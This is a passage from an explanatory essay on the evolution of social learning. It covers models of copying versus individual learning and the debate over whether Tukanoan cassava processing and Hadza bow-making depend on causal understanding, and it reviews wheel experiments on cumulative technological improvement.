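Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a way out of the paradox. A critical social learner copies first, and learns for herself only if the copied behaviour fails. She earns *b* when the copy works and *b* − *c* when it doesn't, so her average payoff is

*qb* + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *c*) = *b* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

When *q* is 0.7, this comes to 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 9.1, compared with 7 for everyone else. The strategy beats individual learning whenever copying sometimes works, because the learner incurs *c* only when copying fails. It beats pure copying as long as copying sometimes fails and the benefit of individual learning exceeds *c*.

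The population gains too. Once everyone is a critical learner, they all have the right behaviour by the end of each generation, so copies fail only when the environment has just changed. This raises *q* to 0.9 and the average payoff to 9.7. The strategy can succeed even when individual learning is imperfect. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that simulates 10,000 learners, critical learners almost take over even though individual learning finds the right behaviour only half the time.

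Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning, once established, can resist pure copying and pure individual learning under most conditions. The exceptions are when copying is very inaccurate, when the environment is highly variable, and when copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than individual learning.

In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 learners on a grid, where they could learn from their neighbours. Pure copying sometimes spread even though it left the population worse off than if everyone had learned individually. Critical learning could solve this problem, although pure copying beat it in some conditions. The researchers explicitly assume that learners can tell when a behaviour does not suit the environment, even if they do not know what would, and this assumption matters a great deal for opaque practices.

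### When failures go unnoticed

People who prepare a poisonous root badly may not fall ill for years, and may never connect the illness with the food. The formula for critical learning can be extended to cover such cases, though this extension is a simple illustration and not a result from the published models. Let *d* be the chance that a learner notices when a copied behaviour has failed. Her average payoff is then

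*qb* + (1 − *q*)*d*(*b* − *c*).

If she always notices failures, *d* is 1 and the formula is the same as before. As *d* approaches zero, her payoff falls to *qb*, the same as a blind copier's. With *q* at 0.7, her payoff is 8.05 if she notices half of all failures and 7.21 if she notices a tenth.

These figures understate the harm, because the next generation copies the failures that nobody noticed. If everyone uses this strategy, the share of people with the right behaviour after learning is *q* + (1 − *q*)*d*. Multiplying that share by 1 − *u* gives the next generation's *q*. Once *q* settles down, the average payoff is

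*d*(*b* − *uc*) / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*d*).

With the same benefit and cost as before, the payoffs are:

| Chance of noticing a failure | Environment changes in 10% of generations | Environment changes in 0.1% of generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 9.1 |

When the environment changes in 10% of generations, critical learners do worse than a population of individual learners if they notice fewer than about 21% of failures. When it changes in only 0.1% of generations, they do well even if they notice just 1% of failures. People can therefore miss most of a practice's failures and still do well if the practice rarely goes out of date.

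The comparison overstates how well individual learners do, because it assumes that they can always find the right behaviour at a cost of 3. If hidden causes prevent people from noticing and correcting failures in copied practices, people will probably miss failures in their own inventions too. If this raised the cost of individual learning from 3 to 8, people would need to copy more. In Rogers' model, copiers would make up about 97% of the population, and everyone would earn only 2.

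### A tournament of strategies

Critical learning is only one of many ways to combine copying with individual learning. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared a wider range in a computer tournament that offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries.

The simulated world offered 100 behaviours. Most had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and any payoff could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating revealed a new behaviour and its exact payoff. Observing revealed a behaviour that another agent was performing, along with an unreliable estimate of its payoff. Exploiting meant performing a behaviour the agent already knew, and it was the only move that earned a payoff. Agents had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the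 offspring that replaced them.

The strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a range of conditions. The winner, discountmachine, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by observing. When the organisers altered discountmachine so that it could only innovate, it finished last among the ten. This surprised them, because innovating took no more time than observing. Observing also taught the agent nothing new 53% of the time in the first stage, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw.

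Copying won because the other agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. An agent that innovated learned a random behaviour, while one that observed learned a behaviour that another agent had chosen over others. Given the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours is worth 1.5 times the average, and the best of five is worth about 2.3 times. Copying did poorly in simulations where copiers could not benefit from the demonstrators' choices.

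Discountmachine also gave less weight to old information. If an agent learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, and each payoff has a chance *p* of changing per round, its expected payoff now is

*w*(1 − *p*)*ⁱ* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁱ*),

where *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 20 ten rounds ago, the average is 5, and payoffs have a 10% chance of changing each round. The agent should now expect about 10, so a behaviour that it has just seen pay 12 is a better choice.

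Copying remained successful even when observers learned nothing useful about payoffs. A copier can do well without knowing how good a behaviour is if the demonstrator knows. Tournament agents could always know, because they learned a behaviour's payoff by innovating or exploiting. A cook who has never connected an illness with her food cannot choose recipes to avoid it, so the tournament gives much less reason to copy her. The agents also copied each behaviour whole, so the tournament does not show whether a learner should keep every step of a procedure.

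Among the ten finalists, the strategies that ranked highest tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when everyone used them. These strategies relied on other agents' discoveries. If everyone used a strategy that only observed, new behaviours could appear only through copying errors, and payoffs were low when the organisers removed those errors.

### Do people copy too much?

Economists have found a similar problem in models where people can watch one another try unfamiliar options. Each person has a reason to let others take the risk, so the group explores too little. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* reports that experiments give mixed support for this prediction, although in several of them people did explore less in groups.

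However, people in experiments tend to copy less than would maximize their own payoff, as *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* also reports. In Rogers' model, some reluctance to copy would help the population, because the average payoff is highest when 47% of people copy, but selection would raise that share to 74%.

Copying may also be an inefficient use of a group's time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, gave 570 people a task that let them improve their results by combining earlier discoveries. Some worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each, and others in groups of two or four. The people who worked alone for four 25-minute sessions on separate days did better than the chains and the groups. People who learn from others see only part of what their predecessors tried, and members of a group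 may repeat one another's work. But a chain can continue after its first members have died, which matters for a skill that takes longer than a lifetime to develop.

### When accurate copying is worth its cost

In most of these models, copying accurately has little or no downside for the learner. In *Behavioral constraints and the evolution of faithful social learning*, Acerbi, Jacquet and Tennie (2012) asked when natural selection would favour accurate copying if it did have a downside, such as requiring extra attention or brainpower.

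Each simulated population had 100 individuals, and each individual inherited a level of fidelity between 0 and 1. In every round, each individual watched one of the ten best performers and then tried a behaviour. The higher its fidelity, the closer this was to the behaviour it had watched. With 200 possible behaviours and a fidelity of 0.9, for example, it landed within ten places of the demonstrator's behaviour. It kept the new behaviour only if that worked at least as well as its old one. All the populations started with zero fidelity, so at first everyone searched at random.

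When fidelity carried no penalty, it evolved on every task. When it carried a penalty and the environment was stable, it evolved only if the penalty was low, there were many possible behaviours, and the task was peaked, meaning that only one behaviour brought any reward. In typical runs with 100 or 200 behaviours, fidelity evolved when the penalty for perfect copying was a tenth of the maximum payoff, but not when it was a fifth.

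The number of behaviours matters because lives are short. One individual died in each round, so the average life lasted about 100 rounds. With ten behaviours, a random search would find the best one in about ten rounds, leaving most of a lifetime to use it. With 200 behaviours, the search would take about 200 rounds and most individuals would die before finding the best one, so copying accurately is worthwhile even though individuals must give something up to do it.

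When the environment changed occasionally, fidelity evolved on a wider range of tasks, which then included rugged ones, where a few behaviours work well but the results of similar behaviours don't help to find them. When the environment changed very frequently, fidelity was no higher than in a stable environment. Change made no difference on smooth tasks, where behaviours close to the best one work nearly as well.

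The simulations also show that a shared tradition is weak evidence of accurate copying. Populations with only ten possible behaviours came to behave alike without evolving accurate copying, because everyone could find the same solution. If a whole troop of monkeys opens fruit in the same way, a biologist should check how many other ways there are to open it before concluding that the monkeys copy each other accurately.

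As in the tournament, individuals in this model can observe payoffs. They know who the best performers are, and they reject any behaviour that lowers their own payoff. The model is therefore better at explaining why fidelity might evolve for tying a knot, which plainly holds or slips, than why people would copy a precaution against slow poisoning.

### Newer models

*A note on the evolution of social learning* (2025) offers another answer to Rogers' paradox. Copying benefits the group if individuals can learn for themselves on some occasions and copy on others, and if they do not pair up at random.

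The earlier example suggests why both conditions might matter. Suppose that each person copies on some fraction of occasions, and that people learn only from others who copy equally often. Someone who copies too much can then learn only from other heavy copiers, whose information is stale. People who copy on about 47% of occasions do best, earning an average of 7.6, so selection no longer increases copying beyond the point where it helps the group. Real people are matched less exactly with those they learn from, but children who learn mainly from relatives may be partly matched in this way.

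Other recent work asks how learners come to copy at the right times. Most evolutionary models treat strategies such as copying the majority as specialised rules that do not depend on experience. According to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, researchers have documented at least 26 such strategies, and a single general process of learning from rewards can explain key parts of them. For instance, people who do well after copying successful people become more likely to copy them again. Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) point out that earlier work of this kind did not establish how long such learning would take.

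If people do learn from rewards when to copy, opacity also makes it harder for them to learn which steps are worth copying. A learner who copies a step that prevents an illness years later gets no reward that she can connect with the copying, while skipping the step saves her time at once. She would learn from her own experience to stop copying the steps whose benefits she cannot see, unless she had learned from more visible successes to trust the person who showed her.

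## Do people who keep a traditional practice know why it works?

Bitter cassava, also called manioc, is the best-known case of people working hard to prevent an illness they may never connect with their food. The root releases cyanide, and it is the staple food of the Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon. The Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich used their way of preparing it to argue for faithful copying in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes the book at length. Critics have asked whether the cooks understand the steps as little as Henrich suggests.

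### From root to bread

Tukanoan women scrape and grate cassava roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to sit for two more days before baking them. Processing cassava takes about a quarter of their day.

The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues measured the cyanide at successive stages. It fell at each one until the amount left was negligible, according to Mercier and Morin's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*

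The Tukanoans could grow milder varieties, but they mainly grow those high in cyanide. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, began by assuming that these varieties give consistently higher yields. Mercier and Morin add that the high-cyanide varieties are sweeter than other kinds after processing.

The cyanide comes mainly from a compound called linamarin. An enzyme in the root can break linamarin down, but it reaches the compound only when something damages the root's tissues, according to the FAO, the United Nations food agency. Grating damages the tissues, and the cyanide this releases then evaporates or dissolves in water. Much of the later processing therefore depends on grating. The order of the steps matters, and often their duration does too, according to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*.

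| Step | What a cook can notice | What happens to the toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Grating | The root becomes a pulp | The enzyme starts to break it down |
| Washing | Liquid, fibre and starch separate | Water carries some cyanide away |
| Boiling the liquid | The drink is less bitter and does not make people sick | Cyanide evaporates |
| Resting the fibre and starch | The bread is sourer and has a better texture | Most of the remaining cyanide disappears |

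### The cook who stops too soon

Henrich imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who examines the procedure for preparing cassava and decides that it is meant to remove the bitter taste. She experiments and finds that boiling the roots is enough. Boiling also prevents the vomiting, diarrhoea and stomach trouble that badly prepared cassava can cause within hours. She drops the other steps and has more time for her children.

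But boiling alone leaves enough cyanide in bitter varieties to cause chronic poisoning. Years or decades later, her family may develop swollen necks (goitre) or nerve damage, which they could not easily trace to a food they have eaten all their lives. She would not have learned of the danger from her neighbours either, because the traditional method works and she would rarely, if ever, have seen anyone with cyanide poisoning.

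Her mistake is to infer a sensible goal that fits everything she can observe but leads her to stop too soon. She also has almost no chance of noticing the failure, and in that case copying first and checking afterwards works no better than copying blindly. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience.

The mother is hypothetical, however. Her story explains how a reasonable shortcut could make people ill, but it is not evidence about why real Tukanoan women don't take the shortcut. They might have their own reasons for keeping every step.

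### Does the bread taste better?

Mercier and Morin looked for such a reason in the resting step, which is the hardest to explain by bitterness or sudden illness. They emailed Dufour to ask whether resting affects the taste. She replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and more bread-like texture. Tukanoans prefer bread like this and often remark on how well a particular woman makes it. Dufour also described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort".

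This weakens Henrich's argument in two ways. First, a cook who wants good bread, and not just bread without bitterness, will keep the resting step even if she has never heard of cyanide and has no special faith in tradition. Second, the step adds much less work than the figure of a quarter of a day suggests, because most of that time must go on scraping, grating and washing. If she starts a new batch every day, a two-day rest delays only the first one. After that she has bread daily and needs only extra pots and space.

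The reply does not show that Tukanoans know what resting does to the toxin and, if anything, suggests how they could stay safe without knowing. Resting the dough for its taste would then protect them only by coincidence. An emulator who found a quicker way to make the bread sour, such as adding something acidic to unrested dough, might leave the cyanide in.

Mercier and Morin are less convincing about the hard work at the start. They say it is obviously useful because it makes the cassava less bitter and prevents immediate sickness. But in Henrich's account boiling does both, so these benefits cannot explain why anyone would also grate and wash the roots. A preference for bread over boiled roots might explain it, but Mercier and Morin asked Dufour about the last steps.

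Mercier and Morin also concede that the taste may be acquired. Dufour called it a strong cultural preference. Tukanoans could have rested their cassava for generations out of conformity and come to like the result, as people elsewhere come to like pungent cheeses. To find out, they propose giving people from various cultures bread made from rested and unrested cassava. If nearly everyone preferred the rested kind, taste could explain why people began resting cassava as well as why they still do. If only people who grew up with it did, both explanations would remain possible. Researchers would first have to remove the cyanide from the unrested samples some other way, without changing the flavour.

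### Reason and its critics

Slate Star Codex concluded from the cassava story and others like it that for most of history "using reason would get you killed". Benquo (2019), in *Reason isn't magic*, objects that the story compares hundreds of years of accumulated trial and error with a day or so of thought by people who were just trying to get by. The example was also chosen because the harm is so hard to notice. A fair comparison would include the deaths that reasoning has prevented.

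Benquo also argues that nobody has counted what the shortcut saves. A cook who spends a quarter of every day preparing cassava for thirty years spends seven and a half years on it, so a method that halved the work would save her nearly four. That saving has to be weighed against the illness the method caused among everyone she fed. Cassava may also have saved many people in Africa from starving, because it grows in soils and droughts where other crops fail. These are good reasons to doubt that the shortcut was a disaster on balance. But Henrich's imaginary mother can't weigh the benefits against the illness, because she doesn't know about it.

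A reader called fiddler supported Benquo with a calculation, using made-up numbers, that shows why a mechanism proposed after the result is weak evidence. In the example, a surprising trial result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 5% to 32%. Finding a mechanism afterwards raises it only to 34%, because scientists can nearly always think of one. If they had proposed the mechanism before the trial, the same result would have raised the probability to about 82%. The same problem applies to Henrich's account of cassava, which he fitted to a practice that scientists already knew to work.

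Another reader, DirectedEvolution, doubts that the danger is so hard to discover. People in a recent outbreak of cassava poisoning felt dizzy and vomited four to six hours after the meal, and DirectedEvolution argues that farmers who bred the plant for thousands of years must have known which qualities they were breeding for. This is persuasive about raw or barely cooked roots, but it does not answer Henrich's narrower claim about the residue, since he agrees that acute poisoning is easy to notice. DirectedEvolution also quotes an analysis in which soaking the roots for four hours had no effect, while 18 to 24 hours could halve the cyanide, a difference that a cook has no obvious way of seeing.

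Jimdrix_Hendri, also replying to Benquo, suggests that Europeans could have reasoned that people with long experience were taking great care over the local method, and that it would be prudent to do the same until they knew more. The effort is some evidence that the steps matter, although people also put great effort into rituals.

A half-correct theory can be more dangerous than none. In the same discussion, Aaro Salosensaari gives the example of scurvy. The British navy adopted citrus juice in 1795 because it worked, without a proper theory of why. It understood the remedy as giving sailors citrus, and later switched to lime juice that contained very little vitamin C. When the lime juice failed to prevent scurvy, experts decided that bad food caused the disease, and Scott's Antarctic expedition set out poorly equipped to prevent it.

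### When cassava went to Africa

Henrich's main evidence that the method is hard to work out comes from West Africa. In his account, the Portuguese brought cassava there at the beginning of the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Chronic cyanide poisoning is almost unknown in Amazonia, but hundreds of years later it is still a serious health problem in Africa. Some people there do not process cassava at all, and others use methods that make the problem worse. Some groups have developed effective techniques, but these are spreading slowly.

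Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022) give a different account in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products*. They write that the plant arrived in the sixteenth century and that rural Africans soon learned to remove the toxins, for instance by drying and fermenting the roots. Both accounts could be partly right, because a method can remove most of the cyanide and prevent sudden illness but still leave a harmful residue. But if many communities did find effective methods early, modern poisoning is weaker evidence that people could not work them out, since it might instead happen because people do not always have the means to use them.

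### Mozambique, 1981

In a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay, a reader quotes Hans Rosling's account of an outbreak, from the book *Factfulness*. Rosling, a Swedish doctor, was working in Mozambique in 1981 when people in his district began to suffer from a paralytic disease. He suspected poisoning, but was surprised that his patients had not been eating anything new. Their staple was cassava, which they normally processed for three days.

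That year the harvest was terrible across the country, and the government was buying processed cassava at the highest price ever. Poor farmers sold everything they had. They came home so hungry that they ate unprocessed roots straight from the fields.

Doctors now call the disease konzo. It permanently paralyses the legs, and people get it when they consume too much cyanide and too little protein. Children and women of childbearing age are at particular risk. Because both causes are needed, the disease is harder to trace to cassava, since a family that ate more protein could eat the same roots and stay well.

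Rosling writes that everyone had always known the roots needed three days of processing. These farmers therefore left out steps they knew they should perform, rather than reasoning their way to a shortcut, like Henrich's imaginary mother, or failing to learn the method. The outbreak shows how much harm omitting the steps can do, but it provides little evidence about whether people understood them.

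It does show that a step can suddenly become a hardship. Waiting was easy for the farmers as long as they had processed cassava to eat while the next batch dried or soaked. Once they had sold their stock, they had to go without food for the three days that processing took. They may also have underestimated the harm that skipping the processing could do. Rosling adds that nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned, so they knew the rule without having seen what happened to people who broke it.

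Mercier replied that the case concerns a different population from Henrich's, and that the symptoms seem to have been acute, which would make the reason for processing easier to discover. His second point is hard to reconcile with Rosling's remark that nobody had seen the symptoms before. To settle it, we would need to know what the farmers expected the raw roots to do to them, and the quoted passage does not include this.

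Understanding might have helped them, because people who have to adapt a technique often need to know why it worked, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*. A farmer who knew that crushing the roots starts the detoxification could at least have looked for a quicker method that kept that step, while one who knew only that cassava takes three days had to either follow the whole procedure or abandon it.

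### What Hadza bow-makers know

Arguments about cassava rely on guesses about what cooks think. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bow makers directly. The Hadza live in northern Tanzania and get most of their meat by hunting with powerful bows. Over 95% of the men own a bow, and boys as young as three start making their own by copying their elders, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021).

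The researchers wanted to test two theories. The first is that people invent and pass on technology because they understand how it works, and refine it within a lifetime. The second is that improvements accumulate over generations without users needing to understand them. Experimenters have also tested this second possibility in the laboratory.

The researchers interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps, and asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise it makes. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more strength to pull, or if the string were farther from the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with the results of experiments and engineering research.

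The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than aim for the best performance. There was no statistical evidence that older men knew more than younger ones, or that a few experts knew much more than everyone else.

Harris and colleagues conclude that a complex technology can evolve even if its makers do not understand some of its key trade-offs. The bow is a demanding test of this because a hunter sees at once how an arrow flies, whereas a cassava cook may wait decades for a sign of trouble. If people's understanding has gaps even when feedback is prompt, the gaps should be bigger when feedback is slow. Custom may partly explain these gaps, since a man who has only handled bows of one general design has had little chance to see how a different design would perform.

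The finding about age is less certain. A study of 64 people could easily miss a modest correlation between age and knowledge, and the sample included no beginners, since all the men were already competent. The questions also tested what the men could predict in words, and a craftsman can know by feel that a bow is wrong without being able to answer a general question about it.

The results don't rule out that understanding played a part in the bow's history. Bow-makers may have improved some features by reasoning and copied others, and Harris told ASU News that the two theories need not exclude each other. In *Cultural evolution*, the commentary *Current Biology* published with the study, Henrich draws the same conclusion as the researchers, but he isn't a neutral judge because he and Boyd had defended that conclusion for years.

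### How to tell what people understand

Asking people for their reasons sometimes gives a clear answer. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes cooks in the Americas who add wood ash to their cornmeal, which releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the serious disease pellagra. When interviewers asked about it, the cooks said that it was just their custom and was not necessary. This is better evidence of opacity than the cassava case, because it comes from the cooks themselves. Outsiders did not know about the benefit either. According to official statistics cited by Slate Star Codex, about three million Americans fell ill after eating corn without this kind of treatment, and up to 100,000 died.

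But the reasons people give can make them seem to understand more or less than they do. Fijian women avoid eating shark during pregnancy, and sharks there contain chemicals that can cause birth defects. When anthropologists pressed them for a reason, the women said that their babies would be born with shark skin. DirectedEvolution suggests that they may have been teasing the anthropologists, or using a story to convey a real understanding that shark is bad for the baby, much as parents tell children that if they pull a face, it will stick.

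Predictions are harder to fake than explanations because researchers can check them. For example, they can test a bow-maker's claim that a stronger pull makes a faster arrow. If 64 people guessed among three possible answers, about 21 would be right, and there would seldom be 30 or more. Researchers can repeat this for each feature of a bow to learn which parts of the design people understand, rather than judging their understanding of the bow only as a whole.

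A similar test for cassava would separate the cook's goals of flavour and safety. Researchers could show her two loaves, one that has the right sour taste but was made from unrested dough, and one that tastes bland but was made from dough that rested for two days. They could ask which she would give to a child every day, and what she would expect to happen that night and in ten years. A cook who thinks only of flavour should accept the sour loaf, while one who knows that resting makes cassava safer should refuse it, even if she has never heard of cyanide.

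Such a test should not demand a chemist's knowledge. Bokanga, Essers and colleagues (1994) report in *Cassava Safety* that even experts at an international workshop did not know what controls how much toxin builds up in the plant's various tissues, though they considered the way the plant makes its toxins well understood. A cook could choose a safe shortcut knowing only that the roots must be crushed first and that their resting time afterwards cannot be cut short.

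People can copy a correct prediction from someone else. A father who teaches his son to make a bow may also tell him that a stiffer one shoots faster, and the son can repeat this without being able to work out anything else from it. The most informative questions are therefore about changes that nobody in the community has tried, such as making a bow from an unfamiliar material. If the son correctly predicts how that bow and several others like it will shoot, he is probably reasoning from causes. If he does well only on the changes that older men talk about, he may have copied the answers as he copied the design.

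## Can a technology improve without anyone understanding it?

Hadza men make good bows without understanding every trade-off, but nobody recorded how the bow developed, so its early makers may have reasoned more than today's makers do. To learn whether improvement requires understanding, researchers need to watch a technology improve and test what its makers understand as it does. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes a 2019 experiment in Lille that did this with French university students working on a wheel. Maxime Derex ran it with three colleagues, including Robert Boyd, who also worked on the Hadza study.

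### A wheel with four weights

The wheel had four spokes at right angles and a weight on each spoke. Each weight could sit at any of 12 distances from the axle, which gives 12⁴, or 20,736, possible designs. The students had to make the wheel roll down a sloping one-metre track as fast as possible.

The wheel's speed depends on two properties. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to get the wheel spinning and is lowest when all the weights are close to the axle. The other is the position of the centre of mass, or balance point. If the top weight is farther out than the bottom one, the wheel starts top-heavy and speeds up as the top weight falls. But moving a weight outward also raises the moment of inertia, so a very fast wheel has its top weight only slightly farther out than the rest.

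There were 14 chains of five students. Each student had five tries and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next student in the chain received the last two designs and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two.

On the last try, first-generation students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds per metre. Fifth-generation students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds per metre. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so over four handovers the average rose by nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement.

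After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels. For each pair, they said which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference. The average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

### What the students knew

Derex told Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works". This is too strong, because they scored above the 3.3 out of 10 that someone would average by guessing among three answers. The students understood something, but later students showed no sign of understanding more than earlier ones. A small increase is still possible, because the plausible range for the change per generation ran from a fall of 0.34 to a rise of 0.25. At the top of that range, the last students would have averaged about one more correct answer out of 10 than the first.

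The students could also see which inherited design was faster, start from that one, and abandon any change that slowed the wheel. This process, called selective retention, can improve a design even if every change is a guess, because the designer only has to read the wheel's speed. If someone tries designs at random and keeps the best so far, the best of five will on average beat 83% of all possible designs, and the best of 25, the number of tries in a whole chain, will beat 96%.

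The students' changes were not random, though, since most of their wheels were balanced or had a centre of mass towards the top and the downhill side, where it helps. Olivier Morin, a critic of Henrich's cassava argument, told the magazine that imperfect causal understanding is still understanding, and that learners do not tinker at random. The students seem to have had some feeling for what might work, whether or not that feeling helped them compare pictures of wheels. So the experiment suggests that a technology can improve while understanding stays much the same, but not that it could have improved as fast without any understanding.

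### The same wheel in Lyon and Gothenburg

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon repeated the wheel experiment and got a different result. In their chains, understanding rose as the wheels became faster. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the team, says the team was already writing an article arguing that technology improves because people understand the physical world.

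The Lyon team suspected that the "no difference" answer had distorted the Lille scores. It was always wrong, but students who expected the right answers to be evenly spread might have chosen it about a third of the time. The team removed it and wrote two longer tests, with 24 questions and four possible answers. They also tested people who had never tried the wheel. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* that these people understood the wheel less well.

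The "no difference" answer could have hidden an increase in understanding, depending on how the students used it. Suppose the share of pairs they understood rose by 20 percentage points. If they guessed among the three answers only when they didn't know, their average score would have risen by about 1.3 questions, which the Lille experiment would probably have detected. If they chose "no difference" for a third of the pairs regardless of what they knew, their average score would have risen by only about 0.7 questions, which the experiment could easily have missed.

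Högberg and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. They used the ten pairs from Lille but left out the "no difference" answer. The wheels got faster again, but scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. Removing that answer is therefore probably not enough to explain the Lyon result.

Other differences may have contributed. The longer Lyon tests left less room for lucky guesses. The Lyon wheel also had a steel axle instead of a wooden one and could reach 230 metres per hour, so the effect of a good change may have been easier to notice. Because the experiments differed in several ways, comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

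Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They put more weight on the short theories that each person wrote for the next. The quality of these theories, scored from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels.

But each person had read the previous person's theory and could have earned a good score by repeating it without understanding it. It is harder to do well on the picture test by repeating a sentence, and the Gothenburg participants made much less progress on that test. The evidence for growing understanding therefore comes mainly from the Lyon experiment.

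### Removing the causes

People always bring some understanding to a wheel, so researchers who want to find out what transmission can achieve without understanding need a task in which there is nothing to understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex created one for two online experiments with 450 people each, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*.

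Some participants set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others set four sliders, with no mention of a wheel, and received what the matching wheel would have earned. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the 20,736 settings, so knowing a good setting did not help people find a better one. Each setting kept its payoff throughout a chain, so people could still reuse a good one.

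Each version had 30 chains of five people in each experiment, and the best setting paid 40 pence. The average gain per generation was:

| Version | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.2p | 0.7p |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.6p | 1.0p |
| Sliders with shuffled payoffs | 1.3p | 1.0p |

Payoffs rose in every version. With the shuffled payoffs, the gains can only have come from lucky finds that people kept and passed on, so a design can improve even if nobody understands anything about it. The gains were modest, at four or five pence over four handovers, but each generation had only one person. In a larger group, more people would be looking for improvements, and a good design would be less likely to disappear because one person abandoned it.

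People who used sliders earned more when the payoffs were not shuffled, by about 11 pence in the first experiment and 4 pence in the second. Much of the advantage in the first experiment may have come from a preference for symmetry. People in all three versions often began with balanced settings, and a balanced wheel always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.4 pence for an unbalanced one. In the second experiment, the researchers made one weight twice as heavy and rewarded the slowest wheel that still rolled, so starting with symmetrical settings no longer gave people an advantage.

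Saral and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to causal reasoning, but shuffling the payoffs also removes a pattern in the original task, where similar settings often earn similar amounts. With that pattern, someone who keeps moving a slider in whichever direction last helped can improve without knowing why, as the simulated learners did on Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn's smooth task. The 4 pence is therefore better read as an upper limit on what causal reasoning contributed.

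Their conclusion that causal reasoning helps mainly early on is true only of the second experiment, where the advantage seemed to come mostly from the first three generations. The advantage lasted in the first experiment, and even in the second, the statistical analysis found no steady decline from one generation to the next.

A plausible reason it might fade is that the best settings in the second experiment were close to ones at which the wheel would not roll and earned nothing. People with only a rough idea, such as that moving the weights outward slows the wheel, move towards the good settings but don't know where to stop.

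Knowing that the task involved a wheel did not raise payoffs. People who knew began with more sensible designs, but by the end people with plain sliders were choosing similar ones. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes asks of Osiurak's work whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning about physical things. The result bears on that question because, on this task at least, people did as well without any physical information to reason about.

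All of these experiments asked people to adjust something that already existed, so nobody could add a fifth spoke or replace the wheel with a sledge. In Gothenburg, people set the weights on a computer, and some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. Saral and colleagues accept that inventing a technology may take more reasoning than adjusting one. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, still treats it as an open question whether the build-up of improvements over generations depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

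### Passing on a theory with the design

In a second set of 14 chains in Lille, each student also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Speeds rose at about the same rate as in the other chains. Understanding changed little, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test.

Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only 6 received a theory that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Another 32 received a theory about just one of them, and 18 received nothing relevant.

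Students with an inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on questions about inertia than students without a theory, but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students with a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. Some students who had no theory happened to try only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than the centre of mass. This suggests that a partial theory limits what people learn by limiting what they try.

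Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, published a more direct test in 2025. They randomly assigned 200 people to five groups of 40. One group received no theory. The others received a correct theory, one of two partial theories, or a misleading theory that the horizontal weights should be closer to the axle than the vertical ones. Everyone then had five tries, chose a final design that paid triple, and wrote a theory of their own. The shares who ended up with each theory were:

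| Theory | People given no theory | People given this theory |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 45% |
| Inertia only | 43% | 63% |
| Centre of mass only | 18% | 45% |
| Misleading | 0% | 30% |

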